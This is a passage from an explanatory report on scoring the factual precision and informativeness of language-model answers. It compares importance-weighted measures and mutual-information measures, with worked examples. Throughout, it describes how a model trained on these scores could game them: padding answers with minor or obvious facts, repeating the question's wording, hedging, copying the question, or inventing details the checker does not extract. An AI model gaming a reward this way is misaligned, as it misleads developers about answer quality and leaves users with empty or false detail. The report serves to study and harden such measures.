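The program's accuracy was 64 percent on the original stories, 63 percent on those rewritten to fool people, and 51 percent on those rewritten to fool the program. Each set of rewrites worked only against its target. A developer could therefore catch some gaming with a second measure that works very differently from the one used in training.

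A length penalty would not have caught the rewrites that fooled people, because they were shorter than the original false stories, averaging 242 words rather than 275. Another group of readers found that the rewrites followed from the summaries about as realistically as the originals did.

GPT-4o did this with only one set of instructions and no training on the readers' ratings. But the readers rated only detail, and the stories did not answer a question, so the experiment doesn't show that people would overlook useless detail in an answer to something they wanted to know.

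### What a judge adds to a counter

A judge can compare a detail with the question and with the rest of the answer, which a metric that only counts names or claims can't do. Newer judges make such comparisons to catch at least obvious repetition. A judge can also mark down an unlikely source without finding evidence against it, but it may then mark down an unfamiliar real source too.

A judge without access to evidence, like a counter of names and numbers, can give credit for an invented figure if it looks plausible. Developers may also build in a preference for detail. Ye and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues both told their judges to consider "depth" and "level of detail", among other qualities. Their instructions also list relevance, but leave the judge to decide how much each quality should count.

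Unlike a counter's weakness, which is visible in its formula, a judge's weakness has to be measured, and it varies between models. Adding an invented citation to the better answer reversed 8 verdicts per 100 for one typed decision model and 38 for another. Replacing one judge with another during training may therefore change which details earn a reward, even if the instructions stay the same.

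## Weighting claims by importance to the question

When an LLM judge grades a whole answer, a developer can't easily inspect how much weight each detail receives. Importance weighting gives each claim its own weight. *MAD-Fact* illustrates the need for these weights with two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. Each answer makes four claims and gets one wrong, so both have a factual precision of 75 percent. One correctly names the Zhuang but gives a population figure that is slightly too low. The other misleads the person who asked by naming the Han, who are the majority.

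Background claims usually outnumber claims that answer the question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had annotators label 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of these, 25 percent answered the question directly, 65 percent gave related information, and 9 percent were irrelevant.

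### How importance differs from surprisal

Core's weights measure how surprising a claim is, regardless of the question. Suppose someone asks whether Michael Collins walked on the Moon. The correct answer is that he didn't, but this is true of almost everyone, so the claim has a surprisal close to zero and Core might discard it. The claim that he was born in Rome is much more surprising but doesn't answer the question. An importance weight would be high for the first claim and low for the second. Unlike Core's weights, it can also be used to calculate the score.

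In 2003, assessors at TREC, an American evaluation program for search systems, began labeling facts by importance. They listed the facts that a good answer might contain and marked each one "vital" or "okay", meaning good to have but not necessary. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure with GPT-4o, which writes the list from relevant documents, labels each fact and checks which ones an answer contains.

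### When the central fact is wrong

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether factuality scores are sensitive to errors in the most important information. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. It then made two altered copies of every answer, one with the key information removed and one with it changed. For example, it changed Apache to Sioux in the answer to a question about Geronimo's tribe.

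The researchers also proposed a set of measures called VITAL. GPT-4o labels each claim in an answer "vital", "okay" or "less important" to the question, regardless of whether the claim is true. Vital precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. A stricter measure flags the whole answer if any vital claim lacks support. Two corresponding measures of recall use a list of vital facts that GPT-4o extracts from source documents.

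The table shows the results, in percent, for the 3,000 questions that have a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary precision (FActScore) | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers flagged for a missing vital fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

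A wrong key fact lowered ordinary precision by 6 points and vital precision by 24. Most of this difference arises because vital precision is calculated over fewer claims. The original answers had about 22 claims on average, of which 4 were vital, so one more error lowers ordinary precision by about 4.5 points and vital precision by about 23.

The flag for unsupported claims caught almost 90 percent of the wrong answers, but it also marked 45 percent of the originals. Although some of the originals may have contained real errors, a developer who relied on the flag would still have to check many undamaged answers.

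#### Evading the question

Neither precision measure detected when the key fact was missing. In one example, the question is who wrote the song "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". After GPT-4o removed the songwriters' names, none of the remaining claims was vital. The published formula never flags an answer without vital claims, and the vital precision of such an answer is undefined (zero divided by zero). A model could therefore avoid the flag by not answering the question, unless the score also included vital recall.

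In the same example, GPT-4o marked the claim that "I Wanna Dance with Somebody" is a song as less important, so this obvious truth can't raise vital precision. But in the version with the wrong songwriters, it labeled four claims "vital": the two wrong names, that the duo wrote the song, and that they wrote it for Whitney Houston. In the original answer, the claim about Houston was only "okay". If a checker accepted the last two of those four claims, vital precision would be 50 percent even though both names are wrong.

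A model in training could learn to write more claims like these, which repeat the wording of the question without answering it. It could also repeat a correct vital claim, because VITAL doesn't remove duplicates.

#### Where the numbers should come from

VITAL was much less sensitive on open-ended requests such as biographies. A wrong key fact lowered vital precision by 7 points and ordinary precision by 5. GPT-4o labeled 39 percent of the claims in these answers vital, compared with 19 percent for the single-answer questions. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more in a biography than their birthplace or achievements.

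Labels at least avoid the need for exact numbers. The researchers suggest numerical weights as an alternative but say it is unclear where the values should come from. The weights would have to match what users want and might depend on the topic or type of question. The researchers tried weights that decrease steadily down GPT-4o's ranking of the claims. This assumes that each claim matters more than the next, which they say is usually untrue. These weights also distinguished damaged answers less clearly than the flags did.

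### Recall weighted by importance

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, do use numerical weights, but they apply them to a list of facts that the answer should contain. Their program works in five steps:

1. It retrieves documents about the question from Wikipedia, a search engine or another source.
2. A language model extracts facts from them. Its instructions exclude general statements that apply to many things, so obvious truths should stay off the list.
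3. The program groups facts that say nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
4. An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, r, and for salience, s. Relevance is how directly the fact helps answer the question, and salience is how central it is compared with the other facts.
5. The program ranks the facts by importance and can drop those at the bottom. The judge then decides which of the remaining facts the answer covers.

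The importance of a fact is

I = α · (r − 1)/4 + β · (s − 1)/4

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is then

Weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all listed facts

A fact outside the list adds nothing to either total, so a model can't raise this score by including irrelevant facts. Repeating a listed fact also doesn't help, because the program counts each fact only once.

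#### What current models leave out

The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models were generally better at covering the few most important facts than the whole list of facts. The researchers concluded that the models' precision is much higher than their recall. This holds for biographies and for one set of general requests, where precision was between 20 and 33 percent and unweighted recall between 4 and 9 percent. But on LongFact, another set of general questions, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

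The low scores may partly reflect poor lists. A small Mistral model had a precision of 9.9 percent on biographies, whereas another Mistral model's ordinary biographies scored 54 percent on FActScore in the Core experiments. The two tests covered different people and used different checking programs, but a gap this large suggests that the retrieved documents lacked evidence for many true claims. A list drawn from the same documents would also lack many important facts.

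Making more claims did little to improve recall. On LongFact, Gemini made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and had a recall of 44.4 percent. GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per fact and had a recall of 42.6 percent, and its precision was 10 points higher.

### MAD-Fact's pyramid of weights

MAD-Fact weights each claim by how many models make it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and the program splits their answers into claims and merges the duplicates. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models make it, 3 if two do, and 2 if only one does. The weighted claims form a pyramid, with the most widely shared at the top.

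The program then gives these weights to the claims in the answer under test:

Weighted precision = total weight of the supported claims / total weight of all claims

Weighted recall = min(1, total weight of the supported claims / (γ · total weight of the pyramid))

The setting γ is at most 1 and accounts for the pyramid containing more than a perfect answer would need. Unlike Jafari and colleagues' formula, which adds up the listed facts an answer covers, this one adds up the answer's own supported claims. Padding can therefore raise recall as well as precision if claims outside the pyramid have any weight or if repeated claims count separately. The published weights don't include a value for claims that none of the three models made, though the pattern suggests 1.

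Agreement between models can also overstate a claim's importance. If all three models include the same piece of background, it gets the highest weight, even if the person asking has no use for it.

Two people rated answers to 50 questions, and their ratings correlated with the weighted F1 score at 0.701 (p = 0.036). These figures are consistent with a comparison of nine averages, one for each tested model, so they are better evidence that the score ranks models sensibly than that it can grade a single answer. The study gives no such correlation for an unweighted score, so it doesn't show how much the weights helped.

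### One wrong answer, with and without weights

Suppose someone asks who piloted the command module on Apollo 11. The model names Buzz Aldrin, which is wrong, and adds nine true facts about the mission, such as its launch date. It then pads the answer with twenty true facts about other space missions. The list of facts that matter contains the correct pilot and those nine facts about Apollo 11.

The table compares four sets of weights. The second row follows MAD-Fact's pattern, and the other numbers are invented. "Listed recall" counts only facts on the list, as Jafari and colleagues do. MAD-Fact's recall uses its own formula, with γ set to 1.

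| Weights | Precision, before → after padding | Listed recall, before → after | MAD-Fact's recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims equal | 90% → 97% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 100% |
| Pilot 4, mission facts 2, padding 1 | 82% → 90% | 82% → 82% | 82% → 100% |
| Pilot 10, everything else 1 | 47% → 74% | 47% → 47% | 47% → 100% |
| Only the pilot counts | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

MAD-Fact's mild weights hardly help, because two facts about the mission count as much as the name of the pilot. A weight of 10 lowers the original answer's precision to 47 percent, but the padding brings it back up to 74. With n facts of weight w added, precision in the third row is

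(9 + n · w) / (19 + n · w)

This approaches 100 percent as n grows, however small w is. Reaching 90 percent takes 81 added facts when w is 1 and 810 when w is 0.1. A small weight therefore makes padding less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

Padding doesn't change listed recall, but it improves precision, so a score that combines the two still rises. In the third row, F1 rises from 47 to 58 percent. Giving unlisted claims no weight would prevent this, but it would also let the model invent details outside the list without a penalty.

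### Finding a fuller list of what matters

A fixed list works only if it contains the facts that matter. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by using Formula 1 racing, which has detailed public records. A program uses fixed rules to extract facts about each strategic decision from timing data, such as when a driver stopped, which tires the team fitted and whether the move worked. The dataset covers 7,253 decisions from 157 races.

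The most precise model wasn't always the most informative. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, 89 percent, but covered only 46 percent of the listed facts and had the lowest F1 score of six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 82 percent and covered 84 percent of the facts. In English, however, Grok had the highest F1 score.

Asking for more detail didn't solve this. When five models were instructed to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 60 to 47 percent. This result is surprising enough to need repeating, especially since Santillana reports that failed requests to the claim extractor had counted as zeros in earlier runs.

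The list is complete only for the types of fact that the rules cover. In explaining a two-lap defense, one model named Verstappen as the protected teammate and described a swing in the championship. Neither detail was in its data, but the answer received a perfect precision score because the program doesn't extract claims of those types. A model trained on this score could learn to invent details of the types that the program doesn't extract.

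#### GAMUT and a limit on minor facts

Most questions have no such records. For their benchmark GAMUT, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built lists for 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted a list with sources. It checked those sources and researched the question again from scratch to find what it had missed. Trained annotators revised the list, and then the model and the annotators each made one more pass.

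The finished lists average 15 checks. For questions with many acceptable answers, such as which dishes use an ingredient, a check may require the answer to name any two items from a longer list. Naming a valid dish outside the list does not affect the score.

GAMUT also limits how much minor facts can add. It sorts the checks into three groups with fixed shares of the score: 60 percent for essential content, 30 percent for valuable content and 10 percent for context. Each group has its own score:

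Group score = (met + 0.5 · partly met − 2 · contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 · contradicted)

In the Apollo example, suppose the pilot is the only essential check and the nine mission facts fill the other two groups. Naming Aldrin contradicts the essential check, so that group scores −1. The total is −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1, or −20 percent. An answer that left out the pilot would score 40 percent. The twenty facts about other missions don't change either score, and neither would a longer list of context checks.

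Making the weights add up to 1 is a weaker safeguard than GAMUT's limit on each group. *Focal Reward* (2026) describes a training method in which GPT-4o sets such weights in advance for each question's criteria. This fixes the total credit, but twenty minor criteria weighted at 2 percent each would still outweigh a central one weighted at 30 percent. GAMUT's limit prevents this as long as the list's author sorts the facts correctly.

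The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 percent. It missed 29 percent of the checks and contradicted only 4 percent. Gemini may have had an advantage because it also drafted the lists. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, the ranking was the same, but the lists were too, so this doesn't rule out that advantage.

GAMUT measures completeness and ignores false claims that don't contradict a check. If a developer used it as a training reward, a model could raise its score by writing everything that might be on the list of checks, as models did when trained on rubric coverage.

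### Who decides what matters

Experts could write the lists, as in the system described in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), where they sort facts into "must", "should" and "avoid". The "avoid" category lets harmful content count against an answer. But this takes skilled people. GAMUT reports that general annotators could not improve on the model's drafts, so a small in-house team was used instead. Training may require thousands of questions, so a model would usually have to write the lists and weights.

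Models' judgments of importance have matched experts' only moderately. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 experts rated how important various questions were for summaries of medical trials, meetings and research papers. GPT-4o's ratings came closest to theirs, with an average correlation of 0.53, though newer models may do better. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers, so some subjects may have no single correct set of weights.

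Automatic lists are also less reliable for single questions than for overall rankings. Pradeep and colleagues found that scores from GPT-4o's lists agreed strongly with human scores when comparing whole systems, but less strongly on individual questions. This matters more for training, where each question's score affects the model, than for a benchmark, which averages over many questions.

Weighting also increases the effect of the fact-checker's errors on the score, because the claims that answer the question would count most. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on those claims than on supporting ones, by 4 to 12 points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6 percent, but only 67.0 percent on the claims that answered the question.

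## Scoring an answer by the information it shares with another

Importance weights require someone to list what a good answer should contain. Another kind of measure compares the answer with a reference, which is a second answer to the same task. The reference's writer must have worked independently, but the reference doesn't have to be correct or complete.

The idea comes from peer prediction, a method for paying people for reports that nobody can verify. It pays for reports that help predict someone else's, because paying people to agree would encourage everyone to give the safest reply. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the method to language models, explains why this can favor the better informed. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but those who get it wrong can't help anyone predict the right solution.

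### Measuring shared information

The mutual information between two texts is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose two reviewers independently judge whether the experiments in many scientific papers are sound. Each approves half of the papers, and they agree on 80 percent. The table gives the probability of each combination of verdicts, followed in parentheses by what it would be if the verdicts were unrelated.

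| | Reviewer B: sound | Reviewer B: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: sound | 0.40 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.25) |
| Reviewer A: flawed | 0.10 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.25) |

Let p be the actual probability of a combination and q its probability if the verdicts were unrelated. Two common versions of mutual information add up the differences over all combinations:

Shannon mutual information = sum of p · log₂(p / q)

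Total-variation mutual information = ½ · sum of |p − q|

Here the Shannon version gives 0.28 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The total-variation version gives 0.30 and cannot exceed 1. Both would be zero if the verdicts were unrelated.

Neither formula measures whether the verdicts are correct. If Reviewer A reversed every verdict, both values would stay the same, because B's verdicts would be just as predictable from A's. Two models that make the same mistakes can also raise each other's scores, because shared mistakes count as information.

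A flawed reference can still support some comparisons. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) relies on a theorem that if one writer's reports are a noisier version of another's, they can't share more information with the reference than the originals do, however poor the reference is. The theorem doesn't rank two writers who each know something the other doesn't.

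### Why filler should earn nothing

The data-processing inequality states that changing a text without new access to the task or the reference cannot raise the information it shares:

I(changed text; reference) ≤ I(original text; reference)

For example, if Reviewer A replaced a random half of the verdicts with coin tosses, agreement with B would fall from 80 to 65 percent and total-variation information from 0.30 to 0.15.

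Adding filler is a change of this kind. Someone can take a finished biography of Michael Collins and add that he was a person, repeat that he was the command module pilot, and add that the Moon orbits the Earth in about 27 days. This takes no further research on Collins and doesn't make another writer's biography of him easier to predict. Ten obvious truths more than doubled F1@20 in the earlier example, but they would not increase mutual information.

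The added details would not lower the score either, because the padded biography shares exactly as much information as the original as long as the original content is still recognizable. An invented detail, such as the 412 rehearsals, lowers the score only if it replaces or obscures a real one. Mutual information therefore removes the reward for padding but does not reward brevity.

### Cheap shared detail

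The inequality covers changes to a finished text, but a model writing an answer still has access to the task, so it can add details from the question or the source that other answers are also likely to contain. For example, two reviews that both restate a paper's title share information even if neither assesses the paper.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) describes an extreme case in which each reviewer can either work to observe something useful about an object's quality or observe, without effort, something that is unrelated to quality and looks the same to everyone. Reviewers who report the effortless observation always agree, whereas honest judgments of quality sometimes differ.

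The effect can be large. Suppose the papers in the earlier example are spread evenly over 16 topics, and each review can include the topic, the verdict or both.

| What both reviews state | Shannon information (bits) | Total-variation information |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Topic only | 4.00 | 0.94 |
| Topic and verdict | 4.28 | 0.94 |
| Verdict, if the topic is already known | 0.28 | 0.30 |

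In the Shannon version, the topic adds about 14 times as much to the score as the verdict. In the total-variation version, the verdict adds nothing once both reviews state the topic, because two reviews with the same topic are already more likely to occur together than by chance, whether or not their verdicts agree.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) notes that earlier peer-prediction methods treat information the same whether it is easy or hard to obtain, so people have no reason to obtain the hard kind. It proposes also asking people to predict what less informed reviewers would say, on the assumption that experts usually know. A simpler remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to count only the information that a reader could not get from the topic.

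### GEM and GEM-S

Nobody can calculate mutual information for real texts exactly, because that would require the probability of every possible pair of texts. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues designed GEM to estimate it with language models:

1. One model rewrites the answer and the reference in a uniform style.
2. Another model calculates how probable the reference is, word by word, without seeing the answer.
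3. The same model repeats the calculation with the answer in its prompt.
4. The score is log P(reference | answer) − log P(reference), averaged over many tasks.

A variant, GEM-S, includes a synopsis of the task in both calculations. For reviews, the synopsis is usually the paper's abstract, so repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score.

The researchers tested both on human reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, comparing each review with two others of the same paper. The table shows how far each change moved the average score, in standard deviations. The score should fall for the first three changes, which remove information, and should not rise for the last three, which add none.

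| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences replaced with uninformative ones | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Whole review replaced with one written from the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Reworded by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Padded | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

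GPT-4o strongly preferred reviews by a model that had read only the abstract. Both versions of GEM scored these reviews lower, and the drop was about three times as large under GEM-S as under GEM.

#### What the rewriting step removes

GEM's resistance to padding depends heavily on the first step, in which each review is rewritten. In the main test, GPT-4o was instructed to reduce each review to short lines such as "The reviewer criticizes …" and to leave out specific details about the paper's content, including its methods and findings. This removes useful detail along with filler. A review that shows a proof fails at a particular step may be reduced to almost the same line as one that only says the proof has errors.

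When Llama 3.2 did the rewriting instead, padding raised the GEM score by 0.14 standard deviations and the GEM-S score by 0.11. GEM's correlation with an instructor's grades of student reviews also fell, from 0.43 to 0.27. The paper reports results for a version without rewriting, but the three figures for rewording and padding are identical to the three for lost information, probably because of a copying error. The effect of leaving out the rewriting is therefore unknown.

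#### What conditioning leaves in

Reviews by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 25.8 on GEM but only 11.5 on GEM-S, which conditions on a synopsis of the paper. When the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated, the score fell to 5.9. Several models outscored the human reviewers on GEM and GEM-S, but none did with the longer synopsis. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong models are good at repeating what authors say about their own work, which human reviewers often don't bother to do.

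GEM-S can't discount easy-to-include details that are missing from the synopsis. A review could still raise its score by naming a dataset that appears only in the paper's tables, if another reviewer is likely to mention it. For an ordinary question, the natural synopsis is the question itself, which contains very little. A biography of Collins could then get credit for giving his zodiac sign, because the sign helps to predict the birth date in another biography. A longer synopsis would discount more of these details, but if it contained the answer, a good answer would get no credit.

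### TVD-MI

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, estimate the total-variation version with a simple question. A language model reads two answers and decides whether they come from the same source. Some pairs do, and others combine answers about different sources. The score, TVD-MI, is

Share of matching pairs recognized + share of mismatched pairs rejected − 1

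If the model recognizes 90 percent of matching pairs and rejects 80 percent of mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. Guessing would give zero.

Robertson and Koyejo chose this version partly because of a theorem about estimation methods that make no assumptions about the texts and depend only on which reports recur. With N pairs of reports, the Shannon information that such a method can reliably certify grows only with the logarithm of N. The limit on total-variation information quickly approaches its maximum value of 1 as N grows.

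The researchers tested TVD-MI on ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. For each dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts under about 30 sets of instructions, some calling for faithful work and others for deception or minimal effort. They report the AUC, the probability that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a pair with one deceptive or low-effort text, so 0.5 is no better than chance. TVD-MI had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.77 on the translations and summaries but only 0.54 on the peer reviews.

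#### Results under attack

Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways. The table shows the AUC after each change. Before the changes, TVD-MI's AUC was 0.77, and the judge's was 0.66 when it could see the original post. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge and the model that compared sources.

| Attack | TVD-MI | Judge with the original post | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
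| Changing the case of letters at regular intervals | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Changing the format and inserting short codes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Adding a fixed string of X characters | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Inserting short codes at regular intervals | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

TVD-MI remained the best of the three at telling faithful texts from the rest, but every attack raised its raw scores, by between 0.03 and 0.11. Inserting codes at regular intervals raised them most. The researchers describe the codes as derived from the context. If "the context" means the original post, two summaries of the same post would contain the same codes, and so would share detail that is easy to add but uninformative.

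A string of X characters is also a very weak form of padding. Robertson and Koyejo say they did not test a writer who adds as much source-specific detail as possible, useful or not, and they acknowledge that the data-processing inequality doesn't cover this attack because the writer goes back to the source. The comparison model might well reward it, since it is instructed to look for shared specific details, facts and entities.

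The peer-review results suggest that this weakness matters. Low-effort reviews scored 0.894, almost as high as faithful ones (0.901) and higher than real human reviews (0.818). Reviews that misreported the paper's results scored 0.893. We would expect this from the example with 16 topics, because a low-effort or false review can still make it obvious which paper it is about. The gap was larger on news summaries, where low-effort texts scored 0.39 and faithful ones 0.70.

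How the researchers classified writers also limits what the translation results can show. One translator was told to add numbers or statistics wherever possible, and the study counted this as faithful translation. A measure that gave the added numbers a low score would therefore have looked less accurate.

### The comparison of August 2026

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these measures with ordinary LLM judges on the same tests. The tests used seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. Three of the five researchers had also worked on GEM.

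Six changes removed or corrupted information:

- replacing the text with one about another task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a model fill the gaps from what was left
- writing a new text from weak context, such as an abstract or a news article's opening
- cutting the text to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its overall verdict

Six manipulations were meant to raise the score without adding information: rewording the text, appending fixed sentences with no content, and making its opinions more positive, more negative, more hedged or more extreme.

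A measure passed a test of lost information if its average score fell significantly (p < 0.05). It passed a manipulation test if its average score did not rise significantly. Not every change suited every dataset, so there were 37 tests of lost information and 30 of manipulation. For the four datasets with suitable human ratings, the researchers also calculated the correlation between each measure's ranking and the human ranking. The last column shows the average of those four correlations.

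| Measure | Lost information missed (of 37) | Successful manipulations (of 30) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 5 | 19 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 10 | 26 | 0.42 |
| GEM | 5 | 7 | 0.30 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 | 0.14 |
| New statement-level measure | 3 | 0 | 0.28 |

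The judges matched human ratings best but were much easier to manipulate. Hedging, such as changing "the method is effective" to "the method may have some merit", makes a text vaguer, yet it raised every judge's score on all five datasets where the researchers tried it. Rewording worked in 22 of 28 tests, while the appended filler worked in only 7 of 28, so the judges in this study were more vulnerable to changes in style than to added length.

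A measure that hardly responds to anything will also pass the manipulation tests, so passing them means less on its own. TVD-MI passed all 30 but missed 15 of the 37 cases of lost information. The statement-level measure did well on both kinds of test, although it agreed with human ratings far less than the judges did.

#### How the statement-level measure works

The new measure splits the reference into claims, which the paper calls statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 decides whether the answer supports each one. It then does the same with claims from references for four other tasks. The score is

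Share of the matching reference's claims supported − share of the unrelated references' claims supported

The second term removes credit for generic content. A review containing only "The paper is clearly written" supports the same claim in reviews of other papers, so most of its credit cancels out. Haiku was easy to manipulate when it graded texts directly but not when it made these comparisons, so the improvement came from changing the question rather than the model.

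The formula resembles the recall scores that use a list of important facts, except that the list comes from another answer. It has no term for precision. Suppose the reference biography of Collins makes five claims and the model's answer supports two of them, for a score of 0.4. Adding ten obvious truths that are not in the reference leaves the score at 0.4. Adding twenty minor facts from an encyclopedia, one of which is in the reference, raises the score to 0.6, and the other nineteen do not lower it.

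Subtracting the score for unrelated references doesn't prevent this, because a fact about Collins rarely supports a claim about someone else. Training on this measure would therefore reward added detail, just as training on rubric coverage would.

#### Texts written from weak context

The statement-level measure missed three cases of lost information, all in texts written from weak context. One was in a summary dataset, and one was in each of the two question-answering datasets. The judges did worse on these datasets, generally scoring the new texts higher than the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose by 1.18 standard deviations on medical questions and 0.69 on general ones.

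On the question-answering datasets, this may not be entirely a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the replacement texts and may have been able to give a good answer from the question alone. The result is easier to interpret for summaries, because a writer who has read only the opening of an article can't know what the rest contains.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The data-processing inequality applies to true mutual information, not to a model's estimate of it. Xu and colleagues show how much protection against manipulation remains when the estimate is used. Let ε be the largest error in the average estimate for the unaltered text or any text that a manipulation could produce.

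1. The manipulated text's estimated score is at most its true information plus ε.
2. Its true information is at most that of the original text, by the inequality.
3. The original text's true information is at most its estimated score plus ε.

A manipulation that adds no information can therefore raise the estimated score by up to 2ε. If ε were 0.1 on the total-variation scale, padding could add up to 0.2 without contradicting the theorem. Nobody knows how large ε is, because measuring it would require the true values. It also has to bound the error on every text a model might write in training, including strange ones where the estimate could be far off.

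GEM's published scores show that its errors can be substantial. Reviews by Claude 3 Opus scored 25.8 with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama as the estimator and 60.9 with an 8-billion-parameter version. Reviews by Google's Gemini Pro scored −0.26 with the longest synopsis, although true mutual information can't be negative. The two versions of Llama ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, so the estimates may be good enough for comparing ordinary reviews.

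*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that Shannon information has no unbiased estimator of the kind the paper's setting requires. GEM's average would be unbiased if the language model's probabilities were correct, but they are only approximations.

#### Padding that nobody tested

None of the three studies tested padding with concrete but irrelevant facts, such as names, dates or numbers. The 2025 study added X characters, and the 2026 comparison appended sentences without content. The 2024 study added general remarks about what each section of a review would discuss and a short summary of the review's main points.

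We can predict some of the results from how the measures work. The statement-level measure would probably ignore a sentence about the Moon's orbit in a biography of Collins unless the reference also mentioned it, and GEM's rewriting step might delete it. A true but unimportant fact about Collins is more likely to raise a score, because another writer may have included it too. Language models can also supply this kind of detail most easily.

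All three studies also used manipulations chosen in advance. Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. Without such tests, the evidence, like the evidence for Core, covers only the manipulations that researchers chose to try.

### Using copies of one model

A developer without independent reviewers could run the same model several times and measure the information its answers share. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that this measurement can understate how much each answer reveals about the task.

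In the first example, suppose both reviewers are copies of one model and each independently misjudges about 11 percent of the papers. They will agree on 80 percent, so their verdicts share 0.28 bits. Each verdict contains more information than that, 0.49 bits, about whether the experiments are really sound. The shared information is lower because the random mistakes of both copies reduce it. If the copies instead always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every paper and share a full bit.

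Robertson proposes measuring the information about the task directly. The program takes one answer and runs the model again on the same task until it gives a matching answer. It also runs the model on new tasks and counts how many attempts pass before one of those answers matches. If the first match comes on attempt a for the same task and on attempt b for new tasks, the score is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(b − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(a − 1))

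where a sum is zero if the match comes on the first attempt. With a = 1 and b = 5, for example, the score is about 2.08. Robertson proves that the average of these scores equals the Shannon information between the answer and the task, measured with natural logarithms. The estimate is unbiased because the program keeps going until it finds a match, however long that takes.

Long answers almost never match word for word, so another model has to group the answers that count as the same. With m groups, a single score takes up to 1 + 2m runs on average, or up to about 1,000 runs for 500 groups. The paper contains proofs but no experiments with language models.

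Random irrelevant detail does not raise the score under this method. In one of Robertson's examples, each answer reports a relevant fact and the result of an unrelated coin toss, and contains exactly as much information about the task as the fact alone. But a detail taken from the task counts in full, whether or not it helps the reader. A model that copied the question into its answer would get the highest possible average score, because the copy preserves everything about the task.

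## What each defense leaves open

Every measure so far gives credit for some kind of empty detail, and the kind depends largely on what the scoring program receives besides the answer.

| The program receives | Empty detail it can block | Cheapest empty detail that still scores | Cost of the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | Repetition, if the program removes duplicates, and platitudes on a prepared list | Invented names and numbers | None |
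| The answer and evidence | Most invented detail | Obvious truths, or nearly obvious ones if the program filters claims as Core does | A search and a verdict for every claim, which took the original VeriScore about two minutes per answer |
| The answer and the question | Digressions, and repetition that a judge notices | Plausible details on the right topic, true or not | A judge's verdict or a list of required facts for every question, and some useful facts wrongly rejected |
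| The answer and a second answer | Filler and inventions that another writer would not include | Minor facts that other writers often include | An independent answer to every question, and comparisons with unrelated answers |

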